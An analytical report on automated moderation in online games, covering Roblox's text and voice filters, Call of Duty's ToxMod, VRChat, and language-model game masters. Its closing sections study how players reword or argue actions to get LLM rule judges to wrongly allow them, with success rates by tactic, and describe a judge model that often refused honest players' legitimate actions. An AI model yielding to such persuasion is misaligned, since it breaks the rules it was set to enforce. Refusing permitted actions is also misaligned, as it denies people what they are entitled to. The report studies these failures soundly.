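Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, checked the filter without the company's help. Roblox provides no interface for collecting chat, so they recorded the chat window on public servers in four popular games (Brookhaven RP, Adopt Me!, Royale High and Berry Avenue RP). They covered the settings for ages 9 and up and 13 and up. Text-recognition software turned 336 hours of video into 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. In a test against hand-made transcripts, the software recovered about 92% of messages.

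Visible masking affected 88,273 lines, or about 4.3%, ranging from 3.0% in Adopt Me! to 6.3% in Berry Avenue. Roblox says it detected violations in as little as 0.01% of the content that users uploaded between February and December 2024. The four role-playing games, where chat is central, may see more masking than average, and Roblox's figure also covers images and audio. But the most likely explanation for the more than 400-fold difference is that Roblox doesn't count most masked text as a detected violation. Someone who saw only the 0.01% figure would badly underestimate how often the filter interferes with ordinary chat.

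Finding what the filter had missed was harder, because two million messages were too many to read closely. The researchers split the chat into blocks of 50 messages, which they treated as conversations, and had a language model pre-select the suspicious ones. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which they could run on their own computers, so that no chat went to an outside company. On 2,000 conversations that people had labelled, the model had a recall of 71% and a precision of 31%.

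Because the precision was so low, people made the final judgment. The researchers kept the more than 5,000 conversations that the model had marked unsafe with high confidence (the paper gives both 5,208 and 7,254). They then read samples from each category, such as grooming or threats, until they found no new patterns. They assessed 440 conversations and confirmed 322 as unsafe.

The 73% figure applies only to conversations the model had picked because they looked dangerous, not to Roblox conversations in general. Kaushik and Hasan describe their results as a lower bound on how common unsafe chat is. That holds for the 322 conversations that people confirmed as unsafe, but not for the thousands that only the model flagged, because many of those could be false alarms.

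The researchers found that the filter usually caught explicit words on their own but often missed harm that developed over several messages. In one conversation, two players went from wanting to see each other to sharing details of a location and proposing to meet that day. The filter masked one line of the excerpt in the paper. In another, a player asked what other apps someone used for texting, which would take the conversation somewhere Roblox can't monitor. Masking also failed when the surrounding messages made it obvious what the hash marks had replaced. Some users adapt to the filter after it masks their messages.

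The audit covers only public servers, and players may behave differently on private ones. Its footage dates from 2024 and 2025, before Roblox introduced compulsory age checks, the larger models and rewriting. The researchers couldn't measure how often messages were wrongly masked, because they saw the hash marks and not the text underneath. Only Roblox, or an auditor with access to the original messages, could measure that.

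Moon (2026), in *Roblox vows to make changes after Australian regulator found yet more child*, reports that in August Australia's safety regulator found Roblox still allowed adults to contact children. This means age checks can't yet be relied on to make up for the filter's weaknesses, though the finding concerns who can contact whom more than what the filter catches.

### Judging messages or conversations

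A message-level filter scores each message separately, while a conversation-level filter scores it together with the messages before it. The difference matters most when the individual words are innocent. "How old are you?" is a normal question between two children building a house together, but it can also be an adult's first step in grooming a child. A message-level filter can't distinguish the two, so blocking the question from the adult would also mask it for every child who asks. A conversation-level filter can use the sequence as evidence, such as a question about age followed by requests for an address and an account on another app.

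Roblox disputes that it looks only at isolated messages. It told Ofcom that it uses AI to find grooming patterns in text and voice, and a Roblox transparency document describes its models as able to consider context. The audit doesn't refute this, because a system that looks for patterns might suspend an account or alert an investigator hours later, and neither would appear in a recording of the chat window. The recordings do show that other players could read the messages.

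If a pattern of grooming becomes clear only at the thirtieth message, people have already read the first 29. Masking the thirtieth achieves little, so a conversation-level detector needs to trigger another response, such as cutting off contact or human review. A false alarm is also much more serious than a wrongly masked word, because a resident is accused of preying on children. Grooming is presumably rare among all conversations, so even a good detector could produce mostly false accusations, for the base-rate reasons set out earlier. This is a strong reason to have a person read the conversation before Roblox punishes anyone, but a weaker reason to delay interrupting contact that might be dangerous.

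The extra computation is another obstacle. With a window of 50 messages, a simple system that rereads the whole window for each ruling processes about 50 times as much text as one that reads only the newest message. Kaushik and Hasan accept that doing this for everyone may be unsustainable. They suggest reserving a slower and better model, perhaps with human moderators, for users who have had more than a certain number of messages masked, and sharing those users' records between games.

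Their evidence partly supports this, because a small group of users accounted for most of the masked messages. But the proposal would probably work better against persistent bullies than against patient groomers, who can avoid the closer check by avoiding blocked words. It would also compound the filter's mistakes. A teenager whose slang the filter keeps masking by mistake would face closer monitoring in every game she joined, possibly without ever learning why.

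### Speaking in the resident's name

When Roblox masks part of a player's message, everyone in the chat can see that words were removed. When it rewrites the message, it puts new words in the chat under her name, so the administrator is speaking for her rather than only restricting what she may say.

There is a good case for rewriting swear words instead of replacing them with hash marks. The friend in Roblox's example needs the warning about the monster more than its exact wording, and a warning that arrives as hash marks is useless to him. Both methods spare children the swearing. Rajiv Bhatia, the vice president who presented the feature for Roblox, argues that it "reduces friction in chat" while keeping the same standards. The notice also matters, because without it players would take the replacement for the sender's own words. Members of the company's Teen Council welcomed the change,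 although Roblox chose which of them to quote.

Roblox hopes that seeing acceptable wording will teach players to use it, but rewriting their messages could also weaken their incentive to do so. Under masking, a player who swore lost her message, which gave her an immediate reason to rephrase it. Now Roblox rephrases the message for her and it gets through, so only the notice and the threat of a later penalty discourage her from swearing. An experiment could show which effect is larger.

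Rewriting can change what a message means. Readers use swearing to judge how urgent, angry or friendly a remark is. If a furious player comes across as mildly annoyed, teammates may go on teasing him. The problem is more serious for someone receiving abuse, who sees a polite sentence and a notice and has to guess how hostile the original was before deciding whether to block or report the sender. Roblox acknowledges that it "won't always rephrase things perfectly". A bad rewrite can be a fluent sentence that the sender never meant, which makes the error harder to spot than in a wrongly masked message that looks incomplete, and the notice doesn't show how far the rewrite departs from the original.

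Roblox describes no step at which the sender approves the rewritten message before it appears. She has accepted terms of use that allow moderation, but agreeing that Roblox may block her sentence doesn't mean she endorses whatever its model writes instead. Some people would rather have their words replaced with hash marks than appear to say something they didn't write.

Roblox could let the sender see the proposed wording and then send, edit or drop it. In a fast game this might take too long, and a warning to a friend could arrive too late. A setting that lets each player choose masking over rewriting would barely slow the chat and would answer most of the objection about consent. The company promises "additional controls for users" but doesn't say whether this setting will be one of them.

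Penalising the sender for her original message is consistent, since she wrote it, but Roblox is at fault if the rewrite offends someone or misdirects a teammate. Anyone handling a complaint about the rewrite would need to see both versions.

With those protections, rewriting profanity seems better than masking it. But profanity is the easy case, because a sentence usually keeps most of its meaning without the swear word. Roblox's long-term goal is to stop using hash marks entirely, and other messages are harder to rewrite. A message containing a phone number can't be rewritten to both keep its point and obey the rules, and a polite version of a racist insult would hide a threat from the person it was aimed at. Political speech would be even harder. The community standards printed in Roblox's 2023 report prohibited discussion of sitting elected officials and current candidates. If that rule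 remained and rewriting extended to it, a player could type an opinion about her president and the AI could publish a milder one under her name.

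## Voice chat judged by machine: Roblox, Call of Duty and social VR

Software usually judges live speech only after other players have heard it. A typed message can be held briefly while a filter checks it, but even a short delay in speech would leave players talking over one another. A voice moderator can therefore only warn, mute or punish the speaker, and perhaps prevent the next remark.

Speech is also harder to interpret than text. In a shooter, "I'm going to kill you" may be a real threat or just a comment about the game. Tone often shows which is meant, but a transcript doesn't record it. Friends insult each other for fun, several people talk at once, and speech-recognition software can mishear an unfamiliar accent.

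According to *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (2024), the usual method is to transcribe the speech and run a text classifier on the transcript. Classifiers that work on the sound itself had shown promise, but few developers had enough real recordings to train them. Roblox had enough and built such a classifier. Activision instead uses an outside company's staged system, which screens speech with little computation and examines only the suspicious parts closely.

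### From a sound clip to a warning

Roblox lets anyone download its voice classifier. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) reports that the company trained the third version, released in June 2026, on 250,000 hours of speech labelled by software and 29,000 hours labelled by people. The company's internal system handles up to 10,000 requests per second.

The classifier takes a clip of up to about 15 seconds and produces eight scores. They cover requests for personal information, discrimination, harassment, sexual content, illegal or regulated goods, dating and romance, profanity, and disruptive noise. If a score passes the threshold, Roblox can show the speaker a warning within seconds. Roblox compares the warning to a polite request to watch your language in a park where children are playing.

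Roblox reports a recall of 61% at a false positive rate of 1%, averaged across languages and weighted by how much players speak each one. These rates are per phrase, according to the model card (the technical description published with the model), so they don't give the share of players wrongly flagged, which also depends on how much each player talks.

Suppose that 1 phrase in 200 breaks a rule. This rate is assumed. Of 10,000 phrases, 50 are violations and 9,950 are harmless:

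- The classifier catches 61% of the 50 violations, or about 30.
- It wrongly flags 1% of the 9,950 harmless phrases, or about 100.
- Precision is therefore 30 out of 130, or about 23%.

More than three flags in four would be wrong. The model card reports a much higher precision, 68.5% for English, but that figure depends on how much abuse the test recordings contain. The precision formula implies that about 3% of the English test phrases are abusive, and about 20% of the Polish ones, for which Roblox reports a precision of 94.9%. It seems unlikely that Polish speakers break a rule in every fifth phrase, so at least some test sets probably contain more abuse than ordinary chat. However, Roblox described the test sets for the previous version as resembling its voice traffic. If about 3% of phrases in ordinary English chat are abusive, about one flag in three is wrong.

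False flags also add up over an evening. Someone who says 100 harmless phrases can expect one false flag and has a 63% chance of getting at least one, if errors occur at random. A system that waits for three flags before acting would still act against about 8% of such speakers. An operator can reduce false flags by raising the threshold above the one in Roblox's evaluation, but the model already misses 39% of violations at that threshold and would then miss more.

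### Warnings or bans

A signal this weak can justify a warning but not, on its own, a ban. A mistaken warning briefly irritates the speaker, but a ban can cut her off from her friends. Warnings also suit people who didn't know the rule, and Roblox found in testing that many violations were unintentional. The company says abuse reports about voice fell by 53% per daily user after it introduced the warnings to all English speakers.

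That figure compares two periods, without a group of similar users who got no warnings. It also counts complaints, which can fall because players behave better or because they think the software is already dealing with the problem. If most warnings are wrong, players will also learn to ignore them.

There is some evidence for harsher penalties. Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior* describes research, conducted with Roblox, in which longer suspensions made repeat offences less likely without driving users off the platform. This doesn't conflict with the case for warnings, because the research was about how severely to treat people with reported bad behavior, and the arithmetic above shows that one flag is weak evidence that someone misbehaved at all.

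Roblox also bans people from voice chat. In a post on its developer forum, *Voice chat moderation AI frequently hallucinates, resulting in a false ban*, a user complains that Roblox banned them without giving a reason and that support staff declined to help with their appeal. A reply says the team couldn't reproduce the error with the phrase the user supplied. This is one person's account, but it shows why a voice ban is hard to contest. Without the recording, the user has to guess which phrase triggered the ban, and repeating the words later doesn't reproduce the original tone, microphone or background noise.

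### The same error rate, unequal protection

Roblox set a separate threshold for each language so that all of them had a 1% false positive rate. The differences between languages therefore show up as missed abuse:

| Language | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Polish | 75.2% |
| English | 67.9% |
| Spanish | 59.7% |
| Arabic | 30.2% |
| Czech | 29.5% |

Innocent Czech and Polish speakers are equally likely to be falsely flagged, but harassed Czech speakers get much less help. Roblox could catch more abuse in Czech by lowering the threshold, but it would also falsely accuse more Czech speakers. Either choice treats the two groups unequally, and only a better model could both catch more abuse and make fewer false accusations.

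Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) reports that the model's English recall rose from 30.9% in the first version to 59.1% in the second, both at a 1% false positive rate.

The model card has no results by accent or dialect within a language, and most of the evidence from elsewhere concerns text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The people who labelled the tweets were part of the problem, since they were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

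*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) includes two datasets of spoken interviews, which are closer to voice chat than tweets are. Speakers who used many African American English expressions were scored as substantially more toxic than others, even when discussing nearly the same subject. This is good evidence that the bias persists in speech as well as tweets, but it concerns word choice more than pronunciation.

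A classifier that works directly on sound avoids transcription mistakes. It can still learn a labeller's bias, and software labelled most of Roblox's training data. An overall false positive rate of 1% could hide a large gap between groups of speakers. If the rate were 4% for one English speaker in ten and 0.67% for everyone else, the average would still be 1%, but the smaller group would get six times as many false warnings per phrase. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that Roblox's model has such a gap.

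Because the model is free to download, a researcher could test, without Roblox's permission, whether it flags some accents more than others. People with different accents would read the same harmless sentences, and the researcher would count the flags for each group. The test wouldn't cover whatever Roblox runs beyond the released version, but the researcher would still learn more than most players can about the systems that moderate them.

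### ToxMod in Call of Duty

Activision began using ToxMod, made by the start-up Modulate, in North America in August 2023 and extended it to the rest of the world except Asia that November. According to Modulate's *The Impact of AI Voice Moderation*, ToxMod first screens live speech for possible violations. It then analyses suspicious exchanges more closely, including slang, tone and how the players are talking to each other, and passes likely violations to Activision's moderators.

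The closer analysis can consider how others react to a remark, which a transcript of the remark alone doesn't show. In GamesIndustry.biz's *Modulate*, the company's Pappas gives the example of someone who joins a group and says one thing, after which everyone goes quiet. The silence suggests that the others didn't take it as a joke.

Staging helps because each later check starts with fewer phrases, and a larger share of them are real violations. In the Roblox example, 30 of the 130 flagged phrases were real violations. If a slower model kept 90% of those and only 5% of the 100 false flags, it would leave 27 correct flags and 5 wrong ones, a precision of 84%. A moderator would then have 32 phrases to hear instead of 10,000. As with cheating, this works only if the second check doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first.

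When the system launched, Rock Paper Shotgun's *Call of Duty's new AI chat moderator* stated that ToxMod only submitted reports and that Activision staff made the final decision. Activision's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024) for Call of Duty is less clear. It describes the system detecting a violation and players being "muted globally" as a result, without mentioning human review. Both accounts can be true if "system" includes the moderators.

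A company of Activision's size could have people review every case. By January 2024, about five months after the launch, it had acted against more than 2 million accounts, or roughly 13,000 a day. At an assumed two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 54 eight-hour shifts a day. The real workload would be higher, but still manageable, because moderators would also hear clips that lead to no action.

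### Who gets listened to

Screening the speech of millions of people costs money, even if screening each person is cheap. Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez tested a way to choose whom to monitor in *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (2025). They had ToxMod's results for 207 million player-matches (one player in one match) from the first month of Modern Warfare III. ToxMod had flagged speech in 0.0372% of them, or about 1 in 2,700.

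Before each match, their algorithm estimates how likely a player is to be abusive, using eight facts such as skill, recent reports and whether she is playing with her own party. It adds a bonus when the estimate is uncertain, so that it keeps learning, and monitors the player if the total exceeds the cost of monitoring. In a simulation on the recorded matches, it caught more flagged speech for the same amount of monitoring than methods based only on each player's past offences.

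This saves money, but it means monitoring people partly because of who they play with. Players were more likely to be flagged when they were with their own party. They may be ruder in front of friends, or ToxMod may be mistaking banter between friends for abuse. The study can't distinguish the two because it uses ToxMod's flags as its measure of toxicity. An operator that followed the algorithm would monitor groups of friends more often, and if ToxMod does mistake some of their banter for abuse, it would wrongly flag more of it.

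Abuse can affect many people even at a rate of 1 in 2,700. Flagged players appeared in at most 0.5% of the matches, but the average player in the sample took part in about 24. If flagged players were spread evenly, around one player in nine shared a match with one during the month. Modulate gives a higher figure for the previous game, Modern Warfare II, saying that at least 25% of players without the new moderation were exposed to severe harassment.

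### Has abuse fallen?

Activision and Modulate both say that it has. Activision's October 2024 progress report adds figures for the following months. *Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games* (Li, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2024) is the only study with a comparison group and academic authors, and it covers moderation in early 2023, before ToxMod.

| Source | Reported change | Compared with |
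|---|---|---|
| Modulate | 25% less exposure to toxic speech in Modern Warfare II and Warzone | Apparently a control group, in the vendor's own analysis |
| Call of Duty, January 2024 | About 50% fewer players exposed to severe voice abuse in Modern Warfare III | An earlier period |
| Call of Duty, October 2024 | 43% less exposure to disruptive voice chat | January 2024 |
| Call of Duty, October 2024 | 67% fewer repeat voice offenders | Before a change to enforcement in June 2024 |
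| Li and colleagues | 25–30% fewer reports against players penalised for voice abuse | Similar players whose penalty came at least a week later |

The company figures may be accurate, but they are weak evidence of ToxMod's effect. A game's audience changes in the months after release, and Activision changed its penalties during the same period. ToxMod also appears to supply the measurements of exposure, so if players learned to phrase abuse in ways it misses, measured exposure would fall. Activision also reports that 80% of players penalised over voice chat hadn't reoffended, but muted players can't reoffend by voice, and some would have stopped without a penalty.

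Outside accounts don't necessarily add independent evidence. *Hearing the Problem* (2025), a teaching case from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, repeats the 50% figure and dates it to August through October 2023. But Modulate itself gives 25% for the North American trial in the older games, which ran in those months.

Li and colleagues, a Caltech team with co-authors from Activision, had a better design. Every player in their data had a violation that human moderators eventually confirmed. They compared players whom moderators penalised on the day of the report with players who waited at least seven days, and adjusted for how well they played. They couldn't adjust for how bad the offence was, and moderators may deal with the worst cases first. The penalty for voice abuse could be a mute, so some of the drop may have occurred because muted players gave others less to report.

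Their most useful finding for an operator is that milder penalties for voice abuse cut reports by 30% and stricter ones by 25%, but the milder group played on about 7% fewer days and the stricter group on 21% fewer. Even the milder penalty was a restriction such as a mute, and the stricter one added a penalty notice, so this doesn't prove that warnings work. The results do suggest that harsher penalties drive players away without improving the behavior of those who stay.

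Activision now often warns players first, too. Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) reports over 8 million warnings and 8.3 million penalties across voice, text and usernames since the launch of Black Ops 6.

ToxMod finds abuse that players don't report. According to Activision, players had reported only one in five of the cases it detected, and Modulate says only about 23% of player reports contained usable evidence of a violation. A system that relied on player reports alone would miss most abuse and spend most of its time on reports without usable evidence.

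### Gestures and closeness in VRChat

In social virtual reality, people wear headsets and their avatars copy their head and hand movements. One user can grope another's avatar, block her way or follow her around without saying anything. VRChat, one of the larger such worlds, had about 45,000 people online at a time on Steam alone in March 2026, according to *Trust and Safety in Social XR* (Redeker, Pfannenschmidt and colleagues, 2026).

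A voice classifier can't detect physical behavior such as groping or Nazi salutes. InterMedia describes how Rec Room, another social world, used ToxMod for speech but relied on people to deal with these acts. Context matters even more for movement than for speech. VRChat lets consenting adults behave in private spaces in ways that it forbids in public ones, so a movement that is harassment in a public space can be welcome in a private one.

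VRChat leaves much of the judging to residents. They can mute or block others, the owners and moderators of a space can remove people from it, and the company's staff decide about accounts. VRChat gives each resident a trust rank, which affects how she appears to others by default. Those in the lowest rank, "nuisance", are generally muted and appear as plain robots. The rank can limit someone without a ruling that she could appeal, as can Trust Factor, Valve's matchmaking score for Counter-Strike players.

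Leaving protection to residents puts the work on the people being harassed, and it can fail. Redeker and colleagues describe an artist who blocked a man who kept harassing her. He began joining her friends' conversations instead. Because the block hid him from her, her friends seemed to be talking to themselves.

A virtual world can enforce some rules about closeness through its physics. A personal boundary, an invisible bubble around an avatar, can keep others at a distance without anyone having to judge why they approached, but it can't stop a salute or an obscene gesture from across the room.

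Researchers are also trying to detect physical harassment in VR. *HarassGuard* (2026) presents a model that does this from images alone, without the body-tracking data that some other detectors need. It identified whether a scene showed harassment with 88% accuracy, and which kind with 69% accuracy. That is promising for a research prototype, but 88% is far too low for automatic penalties. If the model were equally accurate on harassing and harmless scenes, and 1% of scenes showed harassment, only about 7% of the scenes it flagged would actually show harassment.

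VRChat has automated some of the easier moderation work and now checks most of the text that residents enter. Redeker and colleagues found that neither VRChat nor its rival Horizon Worlds gives access to performance figures, so outsiders cannot judge how well VRChat's moderation works overall. VRChat's terms let it close an account "for any reason or no reason", so a resident who loses hers has no right to an explanation under the contract.

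## Language models as game masters: from AI Dungeon to Orchestrated Reality

AI Dungeon, launched in 2019, was one of the first games to let a language model run a whole adventure. Older text games such as Zork accepted only the actions their programmers had prepared, but AI Dungeon players could type anything and the model would continue the story from there. The game had no dice or maps, and *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues, 2025) notes that it also didn't track the state of the world or a character's health.

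Suppose a player types that she takes a crown out of her bag. If nobody has mentioned a crown before, a human game master will probably ask where it came from. AI Dungeon had no list of what was in the bag. The model could only continue the text in a plausible way, such as by describing her holding the crown, which then became as real as anything else in the game.

### Three failures

Huang, Li and Fang (2026), in *Orchestrated Reality*, argue that essentially every language-model game master still works this way, with the narration itself deciding what is true. They trace three failures to it:

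- The world ends with the session. The model's only memory is whatever still fits in its context window, the amount of text it can read at once.
- Prose can assert any change. A sentence can kill a king or refill an empty purse, and nothing compares it with what came before, so contradictions build up.
- One prompt narrates the scene, plays every character and decides the rules. If a good story and a strict ruling conflict, nobody can tell afterwards which consideration prevailed.

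Several earlier research systems did keep structured records, so "essentially every" is too strong. But players do notice the failures. Jørgensen and colleagues built a game master called ChatRPG, whose first version sent GPT-4 the entire conversation on every turn. The eight people in a pilot study enjoyed it, but the number of enemies or items would change, and the game master sometimes failed to account for something a player had just picked up. It also got worse at keeping track of the story as the game went on, probably because the early text no longer fitted in the context window.

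### Plan, Diff, Validate, Apply

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the world in files and let the model only propose changes to them. Every town, character and quest has a file in JSON, a text format for labelled values. The file for the sample town, Stone Ford, lists its gates, alert level and laws, one of which requires weapons in the town hall to be "peace-bonded" (tied into their sheaths). These files are the authoritative state, the single version of the world that every participant's view must follow. Only one component, the world-agent, may write to them.

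Each turn has four steps. In Huang and colleagues' own example, a player standing in the town square decides to enter a tavern:

1. Plan. The world-agent collects the records that matter for this move: the player's position and the two characters close enough to notice her, a barkeep and a guard. It puts them in the model's prompt, so the model doesn't depend on old chat text to know who is there.
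2. Diff. The model returns a passage for the player to read, in which she pushes open an oak door and the barkeep looks up. It also returns a proposed change, which sets her position to the tavern.
3. Validate. The change has to pass a schema check (position is a real field and this is a permitted kind of value), a permission check (a player may change her own position) and a rule check (walking into a public tavern needs no skill roll). It passes all three.
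4. Apply. The world-agent writes the new position to the file and computes a hash of the whole state, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the files changes. It then logs the move with the hashes from before and after, which could later serve residents as evidence.

In symbols, with δ for one proposed change:

valid(δ) = schema OK(δ) and permission OK(δ) and rules OK(δ)

next state = current state with every valid δ applied

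Suppose the player then goes to the town hall and types, "I draw my sword." The model proposes setting her weapon to "drawn". If her file has a weapon field that allows this value, the schema check passes. The permission check passes because the sword is hers. The rule check fails because the law of Stone Ford requires weapons in the town hall to stay peace-bonded. The world-agent discards the change, and the sword stays in its sheath. If she had instead typed that the clerk's keys were in her pocket, the permission check should have stopped her, because she doesn't have permission to change the clerk's belongings.

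Enforcing a town law this way makes it impossible to break. A human game master would more likely let her draw the sword and then send guards, and the town file has an alert level that could rise. Whoever writes the validator's rules must therefore choose, as Bartle described for theft, between making an act impossible and punishing it.

The update formula applies the valid changes and drops the others, so if a player buys a sword and only the delivery fails a check, she could lose her money and get nothing. Payment systems normally avoid this by cancelling the whole transaction when any part of it fails.

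### What the checks miss

The model writes the passage and the proposed change in the same call, before any check has run. If validation rejects the sword move, the model has already described the sword as drawn. Huang and colleagues mention that the game narrates rejections, so something presumably replaces the description, but none of the four steps does this. They acknowledge that nothing validates the narration. The design also only partly separates the game master's jobs, because specialist agents for rules and combat contribute to each turn, but one call still writes the narration and proposes the change.

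Details that no file records can therefore become inconsistent. In one 24-turn session, a character was missing a finger sometimes on his left hand and sometimes on his right. A designer could add a field for injured hands, but no schema will have a field for everything a story might mention.

There is very little evidence so far that players benefit. About five people tested the system informally over three months. Huang and colleagues also found 15 episodes in its records that show the mechanisms working, such as a named entity reappearing 16 turns after it was introduced, but they were looking for successes and don't report how often the mechanisms failed. They have designed a study comparing the system with ordinary chat role-play but haven't run it. In a small pilot, a language model scored the results, and the scores varied too much for them to report an effect.

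Huang and colleagues also describe the next state as depending only on the current state and the player's action. This is true in that forgotten chat history cannot influence it. But a language model's output is partly random, so the same action in the same state can still lead to different results. To replay a turn exactly, an operator would have to store every model response, and Huang and colleagues list doing this efficiently as an open problem.

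In a related experiment, *World-State Transformations for Neuro-symbolic Interactive Storytelling*, Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues let a model choose among three kinds of change: moving an object, opening a location and moving the player. Ordinary code then checked the changes and carried them out. Eight people played two short scenarios, and all finished both.

In one scenario, the player had to solve a riddle to open a cell. The model had the correct answer in its prompt but accepted wrong answers from two players, and the code unlocked the cell. The check couldn't prevent this because an open cell is a legal state of the world, and the error was that the model had misjudged the answers. The code also rejected some reasonable moves. Several players called their pet turtle by its nickname, and when the model passed the nickname on, the code found no object with that name.

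This kind of validation keeps the world consistent but doesn't ensure correct rulings. Although code can reliably check schemas and permissions, many rules depend on what the player did, which a model still has to infer from her words.

### People playing under AI game masters

The experiments with human players are all small. In their main study, Jørgensen and colleagues had 12 people play both the original ChatRPG and a second version with two agents: a Narrator, which tells the story and has to call separate tools for fights, wounds and healing, and an Archivist, which records new places and characters in a database. On a scale from −3 to 3, the second version had higher average scores for story coherence (2.25, compared with 1.00 for the original) and for players' sense of mastery (2.33, compared with 0.68).

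Jørgensen and colleagues report that the second version scored significantly better on nine of 14 measures. With so few players, at most one of these results would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. It is still believable that the second version was better overall, because more players preferred it on every question in the interviews. The comparison can't show which of the many changes made the difference.

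The players' comments are more relevant to rule enforcement. Many described the first version as too permissive. One said that he felt guided by a game master in the second version, but that in the first "I am guiding the game master". Players preferred the less permissive second version.

OpenAI's content filters also placed unplanned limits on the game. They sometimes interfered with violent descriptions, which are hard to avoid in a game with sword fights. A game master that runs on another company's model is also subject to that company's rules, whatever the game's own rules allow.

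The second version still let players skip or contradict the plot, so ChatRPG v3 added an agent that compares each action with a map of the story's milestones before the action takes effect. Twelve people played a prepared adventure for 75 minutes, and nearly all the required events took place. They then saw three scenes again with four different ways of refusing an unsuitable action. On a scale from −3 to 3, a flat refusal scored −2.03 for appropriateness, and nobody picked it as a favourite. Showing the character what would follow from the act scored 2.19. The players mostly accepted limits but wanted a reason for them. These scores measure how players felt about the refusals, not whether the rulings were correct.

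*Large Language Models as RPG Game Masters* (Vanwichelen and Berlaimont, 2025), the master's thesis behind CriticaLLM, uses a separate judge model for enforcement. The judge reads every action before the storytelling model does and either passes it on or refuses it with an explanation. A typical game made 218 requests to language models, about 90 of them to judge players' actions.

Nine experienced players filled in a questionnaire. All nine had had at least one action refused. Six considered the refusals more or less legitimate, six found the checks fairly easy to get around, and six said their choices had little effect on the game.

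Discussing these answers in their thesis, Vanwichelen and Berlaimont write that refusals often felt unwarranted, since most players were playing honestly. In the later paper, Berlaimont and colleagues treat the same combination of honest players and frequent refusals as evidence that the game needs a judge. The thesis's interpretation seems more natural to me, because a judge that keeps stopping honest players is either making mistakes or hasn't explained the rules. But nobody has reviewed the refusals one by one, though this should be possible because the system logged every prompt.

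Some of the refusals were clearly bad. The judge told one player that arrows can't hit ghosts because ghosts aren't physical. In a game with a Star Wars theme, the storytelling model put a spaceship in a dungeon as an enemy, and the judge then ruled out attacking it with a sword. The player couldn't win the fight or leave it, and had no way to appeal the ruling.

### Does the model enforce the rules or give way?

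To enforce rules, a game master must be able to refuse a player's action. This can be hard for language models because they tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy, and players usually want their actions to succeed.

Vanwichelen and Berlaimont tested this by rewriting actions their judge should forbid, such as opening a door without the key, in 11 persuasive styles. The judge allowed the action in 8.0% of attempts when it ran on Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), 10.6% on GPT-4o-mini, 12.0% on Mistral Small and 21.9% on Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters). The largest model was the easiest to persuade, but four models aren't enough to show that size was the reason.

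Begging almost never worked. The most effective tactic was rewording the action, so that "I open the door" became "I activate the access mechanism to the next room". This succeeded in 25% to 40% of attempts, depending on the model. The breakdown by tactic is rough, since one of its rates, 6.67%, isn't possible with the stated 200 attempts. Still, the result makes sense, because rewording, unlike flattery, hides which rule applies to the forbidden action.

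A larger test came out in July 2026. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, used a horror role-playing game whose rules call for a dice roll when an action is risky and failure would matter. They gave 22 models 5,376 short cases and asked each time whether the player had to roll. Language models had written the cases, and experienced human players and game masters had checked the answers. The same action appeared in four phrasings:

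| Phrasing | Example | Average share of wrong rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "I try to climb the wall" | 3.63% |
| Claimed expertise | "As an expert, I easily scale the surface" | 9.58% |
| Irrelevant reasoning | "Since the bricks have rough edges, I can climb up without difficulty" | 17.05% |
| Risk left out | "I quickly hop over the wall and succeed" | 6.78% |

Rough bricks do make a wall easier to climb, so the argument has some merit. But an easier climb can still be risky, and the reviewers had agreed that a roll was necessary in these cases. The models seem to have treated a reason the action might succeed as a reason to skip the roll.

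Nearly all the errors favoured the player. When the rules required a roll, the models skipped it 9.26% of the time, but called for an unnecessary one in only 0.08% of the routine cases. The routine cases were designed to be free of risk, so they were probably easy to judge, and borderline cases might have produced more unnecessary rolls.

Newer models weren't reliably firmer. GPT-5 ruled wrongly in 14.34% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 18.17% and GPT-5.5 in 7.18%. DeepSeek-V3.2, which was seven months old, had the lowest error rate, at 2.47%. The two models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

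The error rates depend heavily on which model wrote the cases. Cases written by Gemini led to errors 17.00% of the time, compared with 2.11% for those written by GPT. This is partly because each model also invented its own scenarios, and Gemini's seem to have been harder, since even their plain versions caused more errors. The study also has no comparison with human game masters, who bend rules too, often on purpose to improve a scene.

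Each test case was a single ruling, but a real player can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the game master, at least one of five would succeed about 61% of the time. The true figure may be lower, because repeated attempts at the same obstacle probably aren't independent. It could also be higher, because a player can learn from each refusal what to say next.

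Chen and colleagues found models that were too lenient, while the Louvain players often met one that was too strict. I think the difference comes mostly from the models' tasks. The Louvain judge was told to look for incoherence, which a model can find almost anywhere in a fantasy story. The Call of Cthulhu models had to decide whether a confident description of success needed a roll. The same model could plausibly be too strict about coherence and too lenient about rolls, and changing the prompt to correct one fault may well worsen the other.

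Moving more of the decision into code would help. If the validator refused to put a character on the far side of a wall without a recorded dice roll, a clever argument could not replace the roll. But a model would still have to recognise that the player was climbing the wall and not walking through a gate, and the player could mislead it by rewording the action.

### Fairness between players

A lenient game master in a single-player game mostly affects that player's own story, but in a shared world, one player's unearned success usually disadvantages someone else. If two players are racing for the same treasure and the game master makes only one of them roll, that player is at an unfair disadvantage and may never find out.

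Leniency also favors some players over others. Chen and colleagues' averages imply that a player who adds a plausible reason to every action would benefit from a wrong ruling almost five times as often as a player at the same table who only states her actions. That rewards people who write fluently and are willing to argue. It would probably disadvantage children and people playing in a second language, although nobody seems to have measured this.

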